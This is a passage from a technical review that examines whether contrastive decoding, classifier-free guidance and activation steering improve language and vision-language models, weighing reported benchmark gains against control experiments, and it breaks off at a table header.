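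The choice of weak partner strongly affected the results. Within the GPT-2 family, pairing the largest model with the smallest worked best. A model contrasted with itself wrote highly repetitive text, and a weak partner larger than the strong model made the text worse. But a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73, well below that of nucleus sampling. Li and colleagues conclude that the weak partner has to share the strong model's failings, and a trigram model makes too many errors of its own.

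When existing texts were scored, repetitive text averaged a log-probability of −0.79 per token under the strong model, far higher than human text at −3.20. The contrastive score reversed the order, with 0.21 for repetitive text and 0.62 for human text. Ordinary samples from the model scored 0.59, so the contrast penalised repetition strongly but barely separated human writing from the model's own. This may be why the method didn't work for summarisation, where the most probable output is already good. With a small summarising model as the weak model, it produced worse summaries than a plain search for the most probable one.

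### Reasoning and factual recall

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to problems with right answers and compared it with greedy decoding. Their strong models were pretrained LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and their weak model had 1.5 billion. They added half the difference between the two models' logits to the strong model's logits, which is a softer contrast than ranking tokens by the difference alone.

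On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, every model improved when its prompt contained worked examples. Accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.3% for the 7B model, from 35.3% to 43.1% for the 30B model and from 51.0% to 56.8% for the 65B model.

These gains can't come from switching from sampling to greedy decoding, because the baseline was already greedy. The plausibility cutoff can't explain them either, because it always keeps the most probable token, which greedy decoding would choose anyway. The cutoff matters more in models that describe images. In tests by Bendre and colleagues, the gain in those models disappeared when the baseline was greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* attributes much of the reported benefit in those models to the cutoff, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

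O'Brien and Lewis tested the cutoff on its own under sampling. It helped when the 65B model gave one answer, but not when they took a majority vote over many. The full method raised the score of a 20-answer vote from 68.0% to 74.0%. Even the unsteered vote scored well above the 56.8% that contrastive decoding reached with a single greedy answer. So on many problems, the unsteered model already favoured the right final answer even though greedy decoding missed it. This fits the latent-ability explanation, although it doesn't account for the further rise to 74.0%.

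The paper reports that contrastive decoding misses fewer reasoning steps and copies less from the question. In 100 hand-checked problems, missed steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, while arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. Differences this small could easily be chance. The finding on copying comes from about 26,000 sampled answers per method. The contrastive answers shared fewer words with the question, but were almost the same length (217 characters on average, against 215) and about as often in a readable format (95.6%, against 95.2%). Longer or better-formatted answers therefore don't explain the gain, but less copying could be a result of better reasoning rather than its cause.

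The method failed on several kinds of task:

- On MATH, a much harder set of problems, the 65B model went from 10.6% to 10.3%. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that contrast can only amplify what the strong model has learned better than the weak one, and that neither had learned much here.
- On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 72.2% to 69.9%.
- On bare arithmetic it fell from 58.4% to 57.6%.
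- On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the 30B model lost 3.6 points and the 65B model 0.4.

The method gave no consistent benefit on GSM8K when the prompts left out worked reasoning. It did help on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, raising the 65B model's accuracy from 84.2% to as much as 88.0%. The model only ranks given endings and generates no text, so a loss of variety cannot explain the gain.

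### Guidance and the comparison with a larger model

In 2023 Sanchez and colleagues brought classifier-free guidance from image generation to language models. They tested 15 models from three families on nine benchmarks at a guidance scale of 1.5. The largest gains were on LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% of PaLM-540B, a model with about 77 times as many parameters. But all 15 models got worse on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, and all four LLaMA models got worse on TriviaQA.

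Their best-known claim is that guidance is as good as doubling the number of parameters. Since guidance runs the model twice for every token, a model twice the size would take about the same amount of computation. On five of the nine benchmarks a statistical test found no significant difference between the two options. Guidance won on two of the others and the larger model on the remaining two. Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that two things are equal, and the published scores reveal how unlike the two improvements are. Pythia-12B is a little under twice the size of Pythia-6.9B:

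| Benchmark | 6.9B, unguided | 6.9B, guided | 12B, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 67.1 | 78.8 | 70.4 |
| ARC (easy) | 61.3 | 67.4 | 64.1 |
| SciQ | 84.3 | 89.7 | 87.7 |
| PIQA | 76.3 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag | 64.0 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| ARC (challenge) | 35.2 | 36.1 | 36.9 |
| BoolQ | 63.7 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
| WinoGrande | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| TriviaQA | 28.2 | 27.2 | 33.4 |
| Average | 60.1 | 63.1 | 63.3 |

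The last two averages are almost equal, but guidance does better on some tasks and the larger model on others. On LAMBADA, where the answer depends heavily on the passage, guidance adds 11.7 points and the larger model adds 3.3. On TriviaQA, where the answer has to come from memory, guidance lowers the score by a point and the larger model raises it by 5.2. Guidance makes a model use its prompt more but doesn't supply the facts that a larger model has learned.

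The 75% human preference for guided chatbot answers also applies only to how well they followed standing instructions. Sanchez and colleagues gave the chatbot GPT4All unusual standing instructions, such as to write a sad response, and used guidance to amplify the difference between these and its default instructions. Raters judged separately which answer followed the standing instruction better and which was more relevant to the user's request. Guided answers won 75% of the time on following the instruction, at the best guidance scale tried, and 52% of the time on relevance.

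On GSM8K, mild guidance increased the share of outputs with a readable final answer, so part of its accuracy gain may come from formatting. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a guidance scale of 1.1 raised the share that a 350-million-parameter model solved in one attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts from 22.0% to 20.1%. The guided model failed every attempt at some problems that the unguided model occasionally solved.

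### Does contrast imitate a larger model?

If a large model and a small one are trained alike, the difference between them reflects the effect of size. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) propose in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that contrastive decoding extrapolates this difference to predict the output of a still larger model. For example, if a token's logit is 2 in the small model and 3 in the large one, adding the same difference again gives 4.

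Their theorem makes this exact if every token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. Let $n_s$ and $n_w$ be the sizes of the strong and weak models, and let $\lambda$ be the multiple of their logit difference that the method adds to the strong model's logits. In this notation, the result has the logits of a hypothetical model of size

$$n_\text{hyp}=n_s\left(\frac{n_s}{n_w}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

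Chang and colleagues say the idea explains several earlier findings. Models from the same family work best because size is then the main difference between them. A large gap in size helps because two distant points show a trend more reliably than two close ones.

Applying the formula to the experiments of O'Brien and Lewis shows where it breaks down. The sizes in this table follow from a strong model of 65.2 billion parameters and a weak one of 1.5 billion:

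| Strength $\lambda$ | Hypothetical size | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 65 billion | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | about 170 billion | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | about 430 billion | 56.8% |
| 1 | about 2.8 trillion | 44.6% |

A real model with 2.8 trillion parameters, trained in the same way, should not do worse than one with 65 billion, and a larger model should not know less trivia than a smaller one. The straight-line assumption may be a fair approximation over short distances, but it fails over long ones. The theorem also doesn't cover the original method of Li and colleagues, which ranks tokens by the contrast alone and so doesn't correspond to a model of any finite size.

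Chang and colleagues describe one way the extrapolation goes wrong, which they call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question clearly point to bees. Both models rate "bees" highly, but only the large one also rates "invertebrates" as plausible. Suppose the logit of "bees" is 9 in the small model and 10 in the large one, while that of "invertebrates" is 3 and 8. At a strength of 1, "bees" reaches 11 and "invertebrates" 13, so the vaguer answer scores higher because its logit rises more from the small model to the large one. The plausibility cutoff doesn't prevent this, since the large model gives "invertebrates" about 14% of the probability of "bees", above the 10% threshold.

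They also compared contrastive decoding on Pythia-6.9B with the real Pythia-12B, using perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the right answer. On science exam questions from ARC, contrastive decoding lowered perplexity by about 15% as much as the larger model did. On CommonsenseQA it lowered perplexity about nine times as much, from 8.38 to 6.18, compared with 8.14 for the larger model. An imitation of the larger model shouldn't surpass it by so much. One possible reason is that this form of the method also flattens the probabilities, which lowers perplexity if the model was overconfident. Flattening cannot change accuracy, which rose only from 65.8% to 67.1% on the same questions.

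To the extent that the extrapolation account is right, a gain from contrastive decoding is poor evidence of latent ability in the strong model. Finding the trend requires comparing two models, so the second model supplies part of the information.

### Contrast within a single model

Later work removes the second model. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) uses looped language models, which run each token through the same block of layers several times before making a prediction, and contrasts the prediction after the last pass with the one after an early pass. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 33.2% under greedy decoding to 36.6% for Huginn, and from 78.7% to 81.1% for Ouro-1.4B. Because no other model contributed, latent ability is a more plausible explanation for these gains, though Yu and colleagues tuned the strength of the contrast and the choice of early pass. Contrasting against pass 20 of 32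 instead of pass 8 lowered Huginn's accuracy to slightly below its greedy decoding score.

They also replaced the early pass with a version of the last pass corrupted by random noise. On GSM8K, this left Huginn almost unchanged at 33.4% and lowered Ouro to 77.0%. An arbitrary contrast was therefore not enough on that benchmark, although the noise did slightly better than the early pass on one set of programming problems.

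Most of the benefit came from a small part of the text. Yu and colleagues identified "hard" tokens, where the model's confidence rises in an early pass and then wavers. Applying the contrast only to these tokens, about 11% of the total, raised Huginn's accuracy by 2.5 points. Applying it to all the others added 1.4, and applying it everywhere added 3.2. The hard tokens were often numbers, arithmetic signs, or words such as "So" that begin a new step. Contrast between two separate models is similarly uneven. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that for pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the two models' probabilities for the chosen token differed by a factor of less than 2.7 at 81% of positions. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) uses this kind of unevenness in a method that applies contrast only where the model has low confidence.

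Contrastive decoding also takes extra time because it runs a second model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ordinary decoding with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about 1.3 times as fast as contrastive decoding with a 1-billion-parameter partner. A comparison at equal running time would spend the extra time on the unsteered model too, for example by sampling several answers and taking a vote.

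### Which prompts improve

If steering raises an average score by ten points, it may have fixed 10% of the answers, or fixed 25% and spoiled 15%. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) looked at each prompt separately in *Commitment Before Realization*. They studied masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. Each of the 13 tasks had 200 prompts and a condition that a program could check, such as using certain keywords, keeping to a length or avoiding commas. They ran every prompt 24 times at each of nine guidance scales, from 1 (unguided) to 5.

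Averaged over the tasks, the success rate of LLaDA, the main model, rose from 53% without guidance to 71% at a scale of 3. Zhou and colleagues then sorted the prompts by how success changed with the scale:

| Type of prompt | Rule | LLaDA | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs guidance | Best scale adds more than 10 points | 62% | 63% |
| Solved without it | At least 80% success unguided, and little change | 23% | 21% |
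| Harmed | Loses more than 10 points at the highest scale, with no compensating gain | 9% | 10% |
| Never helped | At most one success at every scale | 4% | 3% |
| Other | Fits none of these | 2% | 3% |

The two models have similar totals, but their results on individual tasks can differ sharply. LLaDA needed guidance on about 90% of the prompts that forbid commas, while Dream-7B solved 66% of them without it. Whether guidance is needed therefore depends on both the prompt and the model.

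The 62% figure is probably too high. A prompt qualifies if the best of eight guided scales beats the unguided result by more than 10 points, and each success rate is only a rough estimate from 24 runs. A prompt with a true success rate of 50% at every scale would qualify by luck about 63% of the time. The task averages are far more reliable because each uses 4,800 runs. A prompt that goes from 50% to 70% also counts as needing guidance, so the label doesn't mean that the unguided model always fails.

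In most cases guidance had its effect early, and the unguided model could often finish the text correctly afterward. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues looked for the earliest point at which they could turn guidance off with little loss. When they turned it off there, scores on every task stayed within their preset margin of 3 percentage points below full guidance, even though more than half of the positions were typically still blank. On a task that required a particular sentiment, success rose from 66.6% to 70.8%.

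Sorting prompts in this way does not show what causes the gain. Guidance emphasises the prompt, but it usually also makes unlikely tokens rarer, as a lower temperature would. On the sentiment task, mild guidance made the text more predictable to a separate language model, lowering perplexity from 84 to 31. Either effect could explain this drop. Telling the two effects apart would require an unguided run at a lower temperature or a dummy intervention, such as guidance away from an unrelated prompt.

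Zhou and colleagues tried to trace the gain to individual steps. They looked for steps at which guidance measurably raised the chance of eventual success, then applied guidance only at those steps. This did not recover the full gain for most of the prompts that depended on guidance, and the test detected no such step in most of the prompts that depended on it.

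## Control experiments that keep the gain and remove the supposed cause

If a gain remains when a dummy intervention replaces the real one, the supposed cause probably isn't responsible for it. Such controls have cast doubt on contrastive decoding in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination.

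### How the contrast should remove absent objects

A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors, called image tokens, and passes them to a language model along with the user's text. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute object hallucination to two biases from training. The model is biased towards objects that are common or often appear together, and its language model fills gaps with whatever is usual in text. As they added more random noise to a picture of a black banana, the model gave less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green".

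If corrupting the image brings out these habits, subtracting the corrupted run's preferences should suppress them. Leng and colleagues therefore run the same model twice for each token and combine the logits:

$$z_{\text{new}}=z_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{clean}}-z_{\text{corrupted}}),$$

usually with $\alpha=1$. Suppose "surfboard" has a logit of 4 with the clean image and 5 with the noisy one, while "wave" has 3.5 and 2. The new logits are 3 and 5, so "wave" overtakes "surfboard". The method keeps the plausibility cutoff from text, again set at a tenth.

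Two later methods corrupt the run in other ways. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) leaves the image unchanged and puts a misleading instruction before the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector". *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves both the image and the prompt unchanged, but after an early layer its corrupted run keeps only the 10% of image tokens that receive the least attention. All three methods assume that the corrupted run hallucinates more than the clean one.

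### Two tests of hallucination

Much of the evidence comes from POPE, a benchmark that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It consists of six yes-or-no questions about each of 500 images, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present. The absent objects are chosen at random in one version, from common objects in another, and in the hardest, "adversarial" version, from objects that often appear with those in the image.

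Li, Du and colleagues also reported how often each model answered "Yes". MultiModal-GPT gave that answer to every common-object and adversarial question. Its accuracy was 50%, but its F1 score, the benchmark's main measure, was 66.7%. F1 doesn't count correct "No" answers because it combines only precision (the share of "Yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model reports).

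CHAIR, an older measure, checks image captions against a list of the objects in each picture. It gives the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and the share of mentioned objects that are absent. The wording of the request strongly affects both. When Li, Du and colleagues asked the model LLaVA for a "short caption", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were absent. When they asked for a "brief description", 18.8% were absent, and the captions were about 40% longer. CHAIR scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

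### Which errors the contrast corrected

Leng and colleagues mainly compared their method with ordinary sampling, but their supplement includes results for greedy decoding. The table below shows error counts calculated from their precision and recall for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's random questions, of which 1,500 are about objects in the image and 1,500 about objects not in it.

| Decoding | Accuracy | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
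|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% | 408 | 93 |
| Sampling with contrast | 87.7% | 251 | 117 |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 356 | 31 |
| Greedy with contrast | 88.5% | 232 | 114 |

Contrast raised accuracy by 4.4 points with sampling but only 1.4 with greedy decoding. Only the last column shows the number of hallucinations. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding removed two thirds of them, but adding contrast to greedy decoding more than tripled them. Accuracy still rose because the model found 124 more of the objects that were present.

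This gain depends on the mix of questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses an additional test in which three-quarters of the questions ask about absent objects. At the error rates in the table, contrast would lower greedy decoding's accuracy on such a mix from 92.5% to 90.5%.

Unlike LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP improved mostly by reporting fewer absent objects in Leng and colleagues' tests, as the theory predicts. However, the baseline in those tests was sampling. Wang and colleagues appear to have used the same baseline, since their unsteered InstructBLIP scores on one image collection are identical. When Huo and colleagues used greedy decoding for both runs, InstructBLIP's average accuracy on random questions was 84.6% without the corrupted image and 84.5% with it.

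### Pushing the model towards "Yes" on purpose

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang traced the change in accuracy to a general shift towards answering "Yes". They compared contrastive decoding with two dummy interventions that explicitly produce the same shift. One adds the sentence "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the model gives "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, all with greedy decoding. COCO and GQA are image collections.

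| Method | COCO random: accuracy | "Yes" answers | GQA adversarial: accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Contrast, corrupted image | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Contrast, pruned image tokens | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |
| Prompt asking for "Yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 80.5% | 55.9% |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6% | 44.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

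The correct share of "Yes" answers is 50% in both sets. On the COCO questions, the unsteered model answered "Yes" too rarely, so pushing it toward "Yes" corrected more answers than it spoiled. On the GQA questions, it already answered "Yes" too often, and the same push made it worse. The dummy interventions also helped on COCO and hurt on GQA, as the contrast did. This shared pattern is stronger evidence than the close-cases rule's higher accuracy on COCO, because a good choice of how close the probabilities must be for that rule to apply could produce a small lead.

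Subtracting the noisy-image run moves the answer towards "Yes", whether or not the object is there, because that run produces "No" more often. On the COCO questions, the model answered "Yes" 39.2% of the time with the clean image and 28.2% with the noisy one. Noise hides objects, so the model detects fewer of them. In one example, it counted four uncut fruits in a clean picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

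This is the opposite of the assumption the method relies on, that a corrupted run reports more absent objects. However, Leng and colleagues found that noise made models hallucinate common objects more often, so the assumption may hold better in open descriptions than in yes-or-no questions.

### The plausibility cutoff without the contrast

When the baseline is sampling, the plausibility cutoff can also raise accuracy. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about a cell phone that wasn't in the picture, and it gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Sampling gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. The cutoff discards any answer with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability, which here is 9.12%, so it removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly.

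With only two possible answers, the cutoff removes the less likely one when its probability is below one in eleven, or about 9.1%. It turns sampling into greedy decoding on questions where the model is confident and changes nothing on the rest. It should therefore recover part of the advantage of greedy decoding, which is what Yin and colleagues found when they applied it alone:

| Method | COCO random | GQA random | GQA adversarial |
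|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 83.8% | 75.1% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 85.4% | 85.4% | 76.3% |
| Contrast, corrupted image | 87.8% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| Contrast, misleading instruction | 85.4% | 85.2% | 75.8% |
| Contrast, pruned image tokens | 86.6% | 84.9% | 76.3% |
| Greedy decoding, no contrast | 87.1% | 89.4% | 80.9% |

The three contrastive methods here sample their answers and include the cutoff. The misleading instruction adds no gain beyond the cutoff's, but the corrupted image does, at least on the COCO questions, where the cutoff accounts for only 1.8 of the 4.2 points gained. Yin and colleagues therefore overstate the cutoff's role when they attribute nearly all the gains to it. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from the push towards "Yes", since the share of "Yes" answers rose from 39.8% to 46.4%. On both sets of GQA questions, plain greedy decoding scores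 at least 2.8 points higher than every contrastive method.

Leng and colleagues' supplement also suggests that the cutoff matters a lot. On MME, a broader test of image understanding, raising the cutoff from a tenth to half of the most likely token's probability increased the perception score from 1,341 to 1,474. Yin and colleagues later measured 1,475 for greedy decoding without contrast.

Huo and colleagues had already run the reverse experiment in 2024, keeping the contrast and removing the cutoff. On random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.9% with plain sampling, 83.3% with the corrupted image as the contrast, and 82.7% with the misleading instruction as the contrast. They concluded that these two forms of corruption add noise to the logits. Their own token-pruning method still reached 87.2%, so the cutoff can't fully explain that method's gain.

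Contrast can improve on sampling without a cutoff even if the corrupted run contributes no information about the image. Let $m$ be the clean run's margin, which is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Suppose the corrupted run always gives the same margin $c$, whatever the picture. With $\alpha=1$, the new margin is

$$m+(m-c)=2m-c.$$

Doubling the margin has the same effect as halving the temperature, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. If the corrupted run leans towards "No", $c$ is negative, and subtracting it pushes every answer towards "Yes". This simple case would produce both effects Yin and colleagues describe. Real corrupted runs vary from question to question, so the next step is to establish whether that variation helps.

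### Whether the correction targets hallucinations

Bendre and colleagues measured this directly in LLaVA-1.5, using 9,000 COCO questions from all three versions of POPE. They took the questions that the model answered "Yes" under greedy decoding, about 260 of them wrongly and 3,453 correctly. For each question, they calculated the correction, the amount that contrast adds to the margin. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "No" and leave the right ones alone.

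Each method's score is its AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a stronger push towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 means the correction does not distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Method | AUC | Average correction, hallucinated "Yes" | Average correction, correct "Yes" | POPE accuracy |
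|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted image | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.04% |
| Misleading instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.04% |
| Pruned image tokens | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.89% |

A positive correction pushes the model further towards "Yes", and the corrupted image produced one for 96.5% of the hallucinated answers. The misleading instruction pushed in the right direction on average, but only by 0.17. The model's median margin on these questions was 3.16, so a push that small rarely changes an answer.

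The model's activations contained the information needed for a better correction. A simple classifier trained on them could detect whether the object was in the image from the eighth of 32 layers onwards, with an AUC of 0.958. But the corrupted runs retained much of the same information, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share. The misleading instruction leaves the image untouched, so the run with that instruction contained almost as much information about the image as the clean run.

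Bendre and colleagues checked whether the test that gave an AUC of 0.523 was sensitive enough to detect a real effect. They used the classifier to build an artificial correction that targets hallucinations by design, and it scored an AUC of 0.885 on the same test. They then mixed small amounts of this artificial correction into the real corrections to find the smallest amount the test could detect. For the corrupted image, that amount was 0.15 units of margin, about a twenty-fourth of the average size of the method's own correction. For the misleading instruction and the pruned tokens, the fractions were about a ninth and an eighteenth. If a substantial part of the corrupted-image correction had targeted hallucinations in this way, the test would very likely have detected it.

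The pruned tokens have an AUC of 0.691, well above chance, so Bendre and colleagues overstate their result when they say that no method separates hallucinations from correct answers. Pruning pushes both kinds of answer towards "Yes", but pushes the hallucinated ones less.

Another control tests whether these differences between questions are useful. Adding the best single constant to every margin, in place of the contrast, gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding and all three methods. But Bendre and colleagues chose that constant using the same questions on which they scored it, which slightly inflates its accuracy. A fairer comparison replaces each method's corrections with their own average, which requires no tuning. Accuracy then rose from 85.04% to 86.48% for the corrupted image and from 85.89% to 86.43% for the pruned tokens, but fell by 0.11 points for the misleading instruction.

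For two of the three methods, then, the variation between questions made results worse, although in theory it is the part that responds to the image. This control also covers questions that the model first answered "No". The AUC leaves those out, even though most of the corrupted image's gain on LLaVA-1.5 came from them. Bendre and colleagues adjusted the answer threshold of the unsteered model but not those of the contrastive methods, so pruning might still score higher with a better threshold.

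### Captions

A lean towards "Yes" can't explain gains in free-form captions, but a weak decoding baseline can. Bendre and colleagues captioned 500 COCO images with three models and counted the captions that mentioned at least one absent object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Contrast, corrupted image | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
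| Contrast, pruned image tokens | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. The contrastive runs used sampling, so comparing them with greedy decoding changes both the sampling and the contrast. The cutoff-only run is a better baseline for isolating the contrast because it also used sampling. The corrupted image did worse than the cutoff alone on all three models. Pruning did slightly better on LLaVA-1.5 and worse on the other two.

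In another control, Bendre and colleagues kept the cutoff but replaced the contrastive correction with random numbers of the same average and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image, averaged over three runs, fell from 57.2% to 51.4% when random numbers replaced the corrupted-image correction, and from 51.8% to 51.5% when they replaced the pruning correction. A share near one half has a standard error of about two points in a single run of 500 captions, so the 0.3-point difference means little. The cutoff alone gave 53.4%, and there is no obvious reason why adding random numbers should improve on it, so that difference may also be chance. The safer conclusion is that the contrastive corrections did no better than random numbers.

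Pruning on LLaVA-1.5 is the one exception, and may have a small real effect. Bendre and colleagues looked at the object names among the ten highest-scoring tokens at each step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the contrast mostly raised or mostly lowered the scores of real and hallucinated objects alike. With pruning on LLaVA-1.5, it raised the scores of 58.7% of the real objects and lowered those of 61.2% of the hallucinated ones, as intended. This is also the only model on which pruning beat the cutoff alone.

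The strongest results in the methods' favour come from Huo and colleagues, whose paper predates both critiques. Using greedy decoding with and without the methods, they found that pruning raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 79.1% to 83.2%. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.6% to 44.2% with pruning and to 46.8% with the corrupted image. Yin and colleagues also used greedy decoding with and without the methods, but in their captions the share rose from 21.6% to 24.9% with pruning and to 25.4% with the corrupted image. The large difference between the two baselines suggests that the captions differed in length or wording, but this doesn't explain why the effect changed direction. The evidence against the corrupted image is therefore stronger than the evidence against pruning, which needs a replication with the same prompts and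 code.

### How far the result extends

These experiments used fairly small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. The analysis of layers and corrections on POPE covers only LLaVA-1.5 on COCO images, and CHAIR recognises only 80 kinds of object. Newer methods may also work in other ways. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes greedy decoding among its baselines, and checks a draft caption with a separate object detector before applying the contrast. If such a method beats greedy decoding, the gain may come from the detector, so it would not show that the vision-language model already had the ability.

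The result doesn't carry over directly to contrastive decoding for text reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis used a greedy baseline, so neither the cutoff nor a switch away from sampling explains their gains on word problems. The answers are numbers reached through many steps, so a constant push couldn't favour one answer, such as "Yes", across the whole test. Yu and colleagues also found gains on word problems in looped language models, and a noise-corrupted contrast didn't reproduce them. In image captions, however, random corrections did at least as well as the real ones.

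## Activation steering: gains, side effects and control directions

Activation steering, unlike contrastive decoding, usually takes its signal from examples that a researcher has chosen. A gain may therefore reflect the trait those examples were meant to show, something else they share, or the disturbance caused by adding any vector.

### Making a steering vector

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, the averaging method of Rimsky and colleagues. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied it to seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each example consists of a question and two opposed answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The model reads the question with each answer, and the researcher records its activations after layer $\ell$ at the position of the answer. The steering vector is the average difference over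 $N$ examples:

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell}-h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right).$$

During generation, the researcher adds $\alpha v_\ell$ to the residual stream after the same layer. The number $\alpha$ is the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of examples have in common and keeps every difference between them. Suppose activations had only two entries, one that tracks politeness and one that tracks talk about food. If polite and rude replies answer the same requests, their averages might be (5, 2) and (1, 2), and the vector is (4, 0). If most of the polite replies come from a cookery forum, the averages might be (5, 5) and (1, 2). The vector is then (4, 3), and adding it makes the model talk about food as well.

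Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much such a confound harms steering. For ten concepts, they built vectors from a natural mixture of topics and from a skewed one in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. For vectors built from averages, the skew cut the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale that runs to 2. Removing the known topic direction from the skewed vectors raised the score to 0.583. Their own method scored 0.543 on the skewed data without being given the topic. It keeps only the directions along which activations vary more for the target concept than for other concepts.

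Researchers can also get a vector by training a classifier to separate the two groups and using its weights. Another option is to train the vector itself until the steered model gives high probability to the example answers. A third is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look for a direction in the dictionary that matches the concept.

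### Choosing the layer and the strength

No theory gives the best layer or strength, so researchers try many. Raj first tested every layer at strengths of −1 and 1 and found the layer where the results differed most. Raj then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and its neighbours, a total of nine layers. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B.

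Searching for the best layer and strength can produce an apparent gain even when the vector has no effect. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 50% at every setting. On a test of 100 questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. If the settings gave independent results, the best of 14 strengths would score about 58.5% on average, and the best of 81 combinations of layer and strength about 62%. On new questions, the selected setting would average 50%. In practice, neighbouring settings give similar answers, so the inflation is smaller, but it always favours steering because the unsteered model has no settings to tune.

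The remedy is to choose settings on some questions and score them on others. Raj froze 109 settings before testing them on new questions, and the average gain hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.124. Raj had accepted a steering strength only if accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by no more than a set limit, with allowance for sampling error. With a limit of one percentage point, 23 of 24 settings kept their gain in behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed both tests. One reason for the failures is that selection favours settings whose measured losses happened to be small, but Raj also attributes some of those at the one-point limit to wide error margins.

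Other papers separate tuning from scoring less cleanly. Xenos and colleagues tuned each method for each concept by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, then chose the final values by a vote across the folds, so every prompt probably had some influence on the settings used to score it. Their method has two settings that simpler methods lack, and holding both fixed lowered its score by 0.14 to 0.19 on a benchmark with ten prompts per concept. Some of that difference may come from choosing settings that happened to suit those prompts.

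### Early results on truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues reported the best-known early gain in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). For each attention head in LLaMA-7B (a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier positions), they trained a classifier to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best head's classifier was right 83.3% of the time. They then selected 48 heads and, while the model wrote, shifted each head's output in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones.

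Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so dividing it by the truthful share gives the informative share. All runs used greedy decoding.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Product | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
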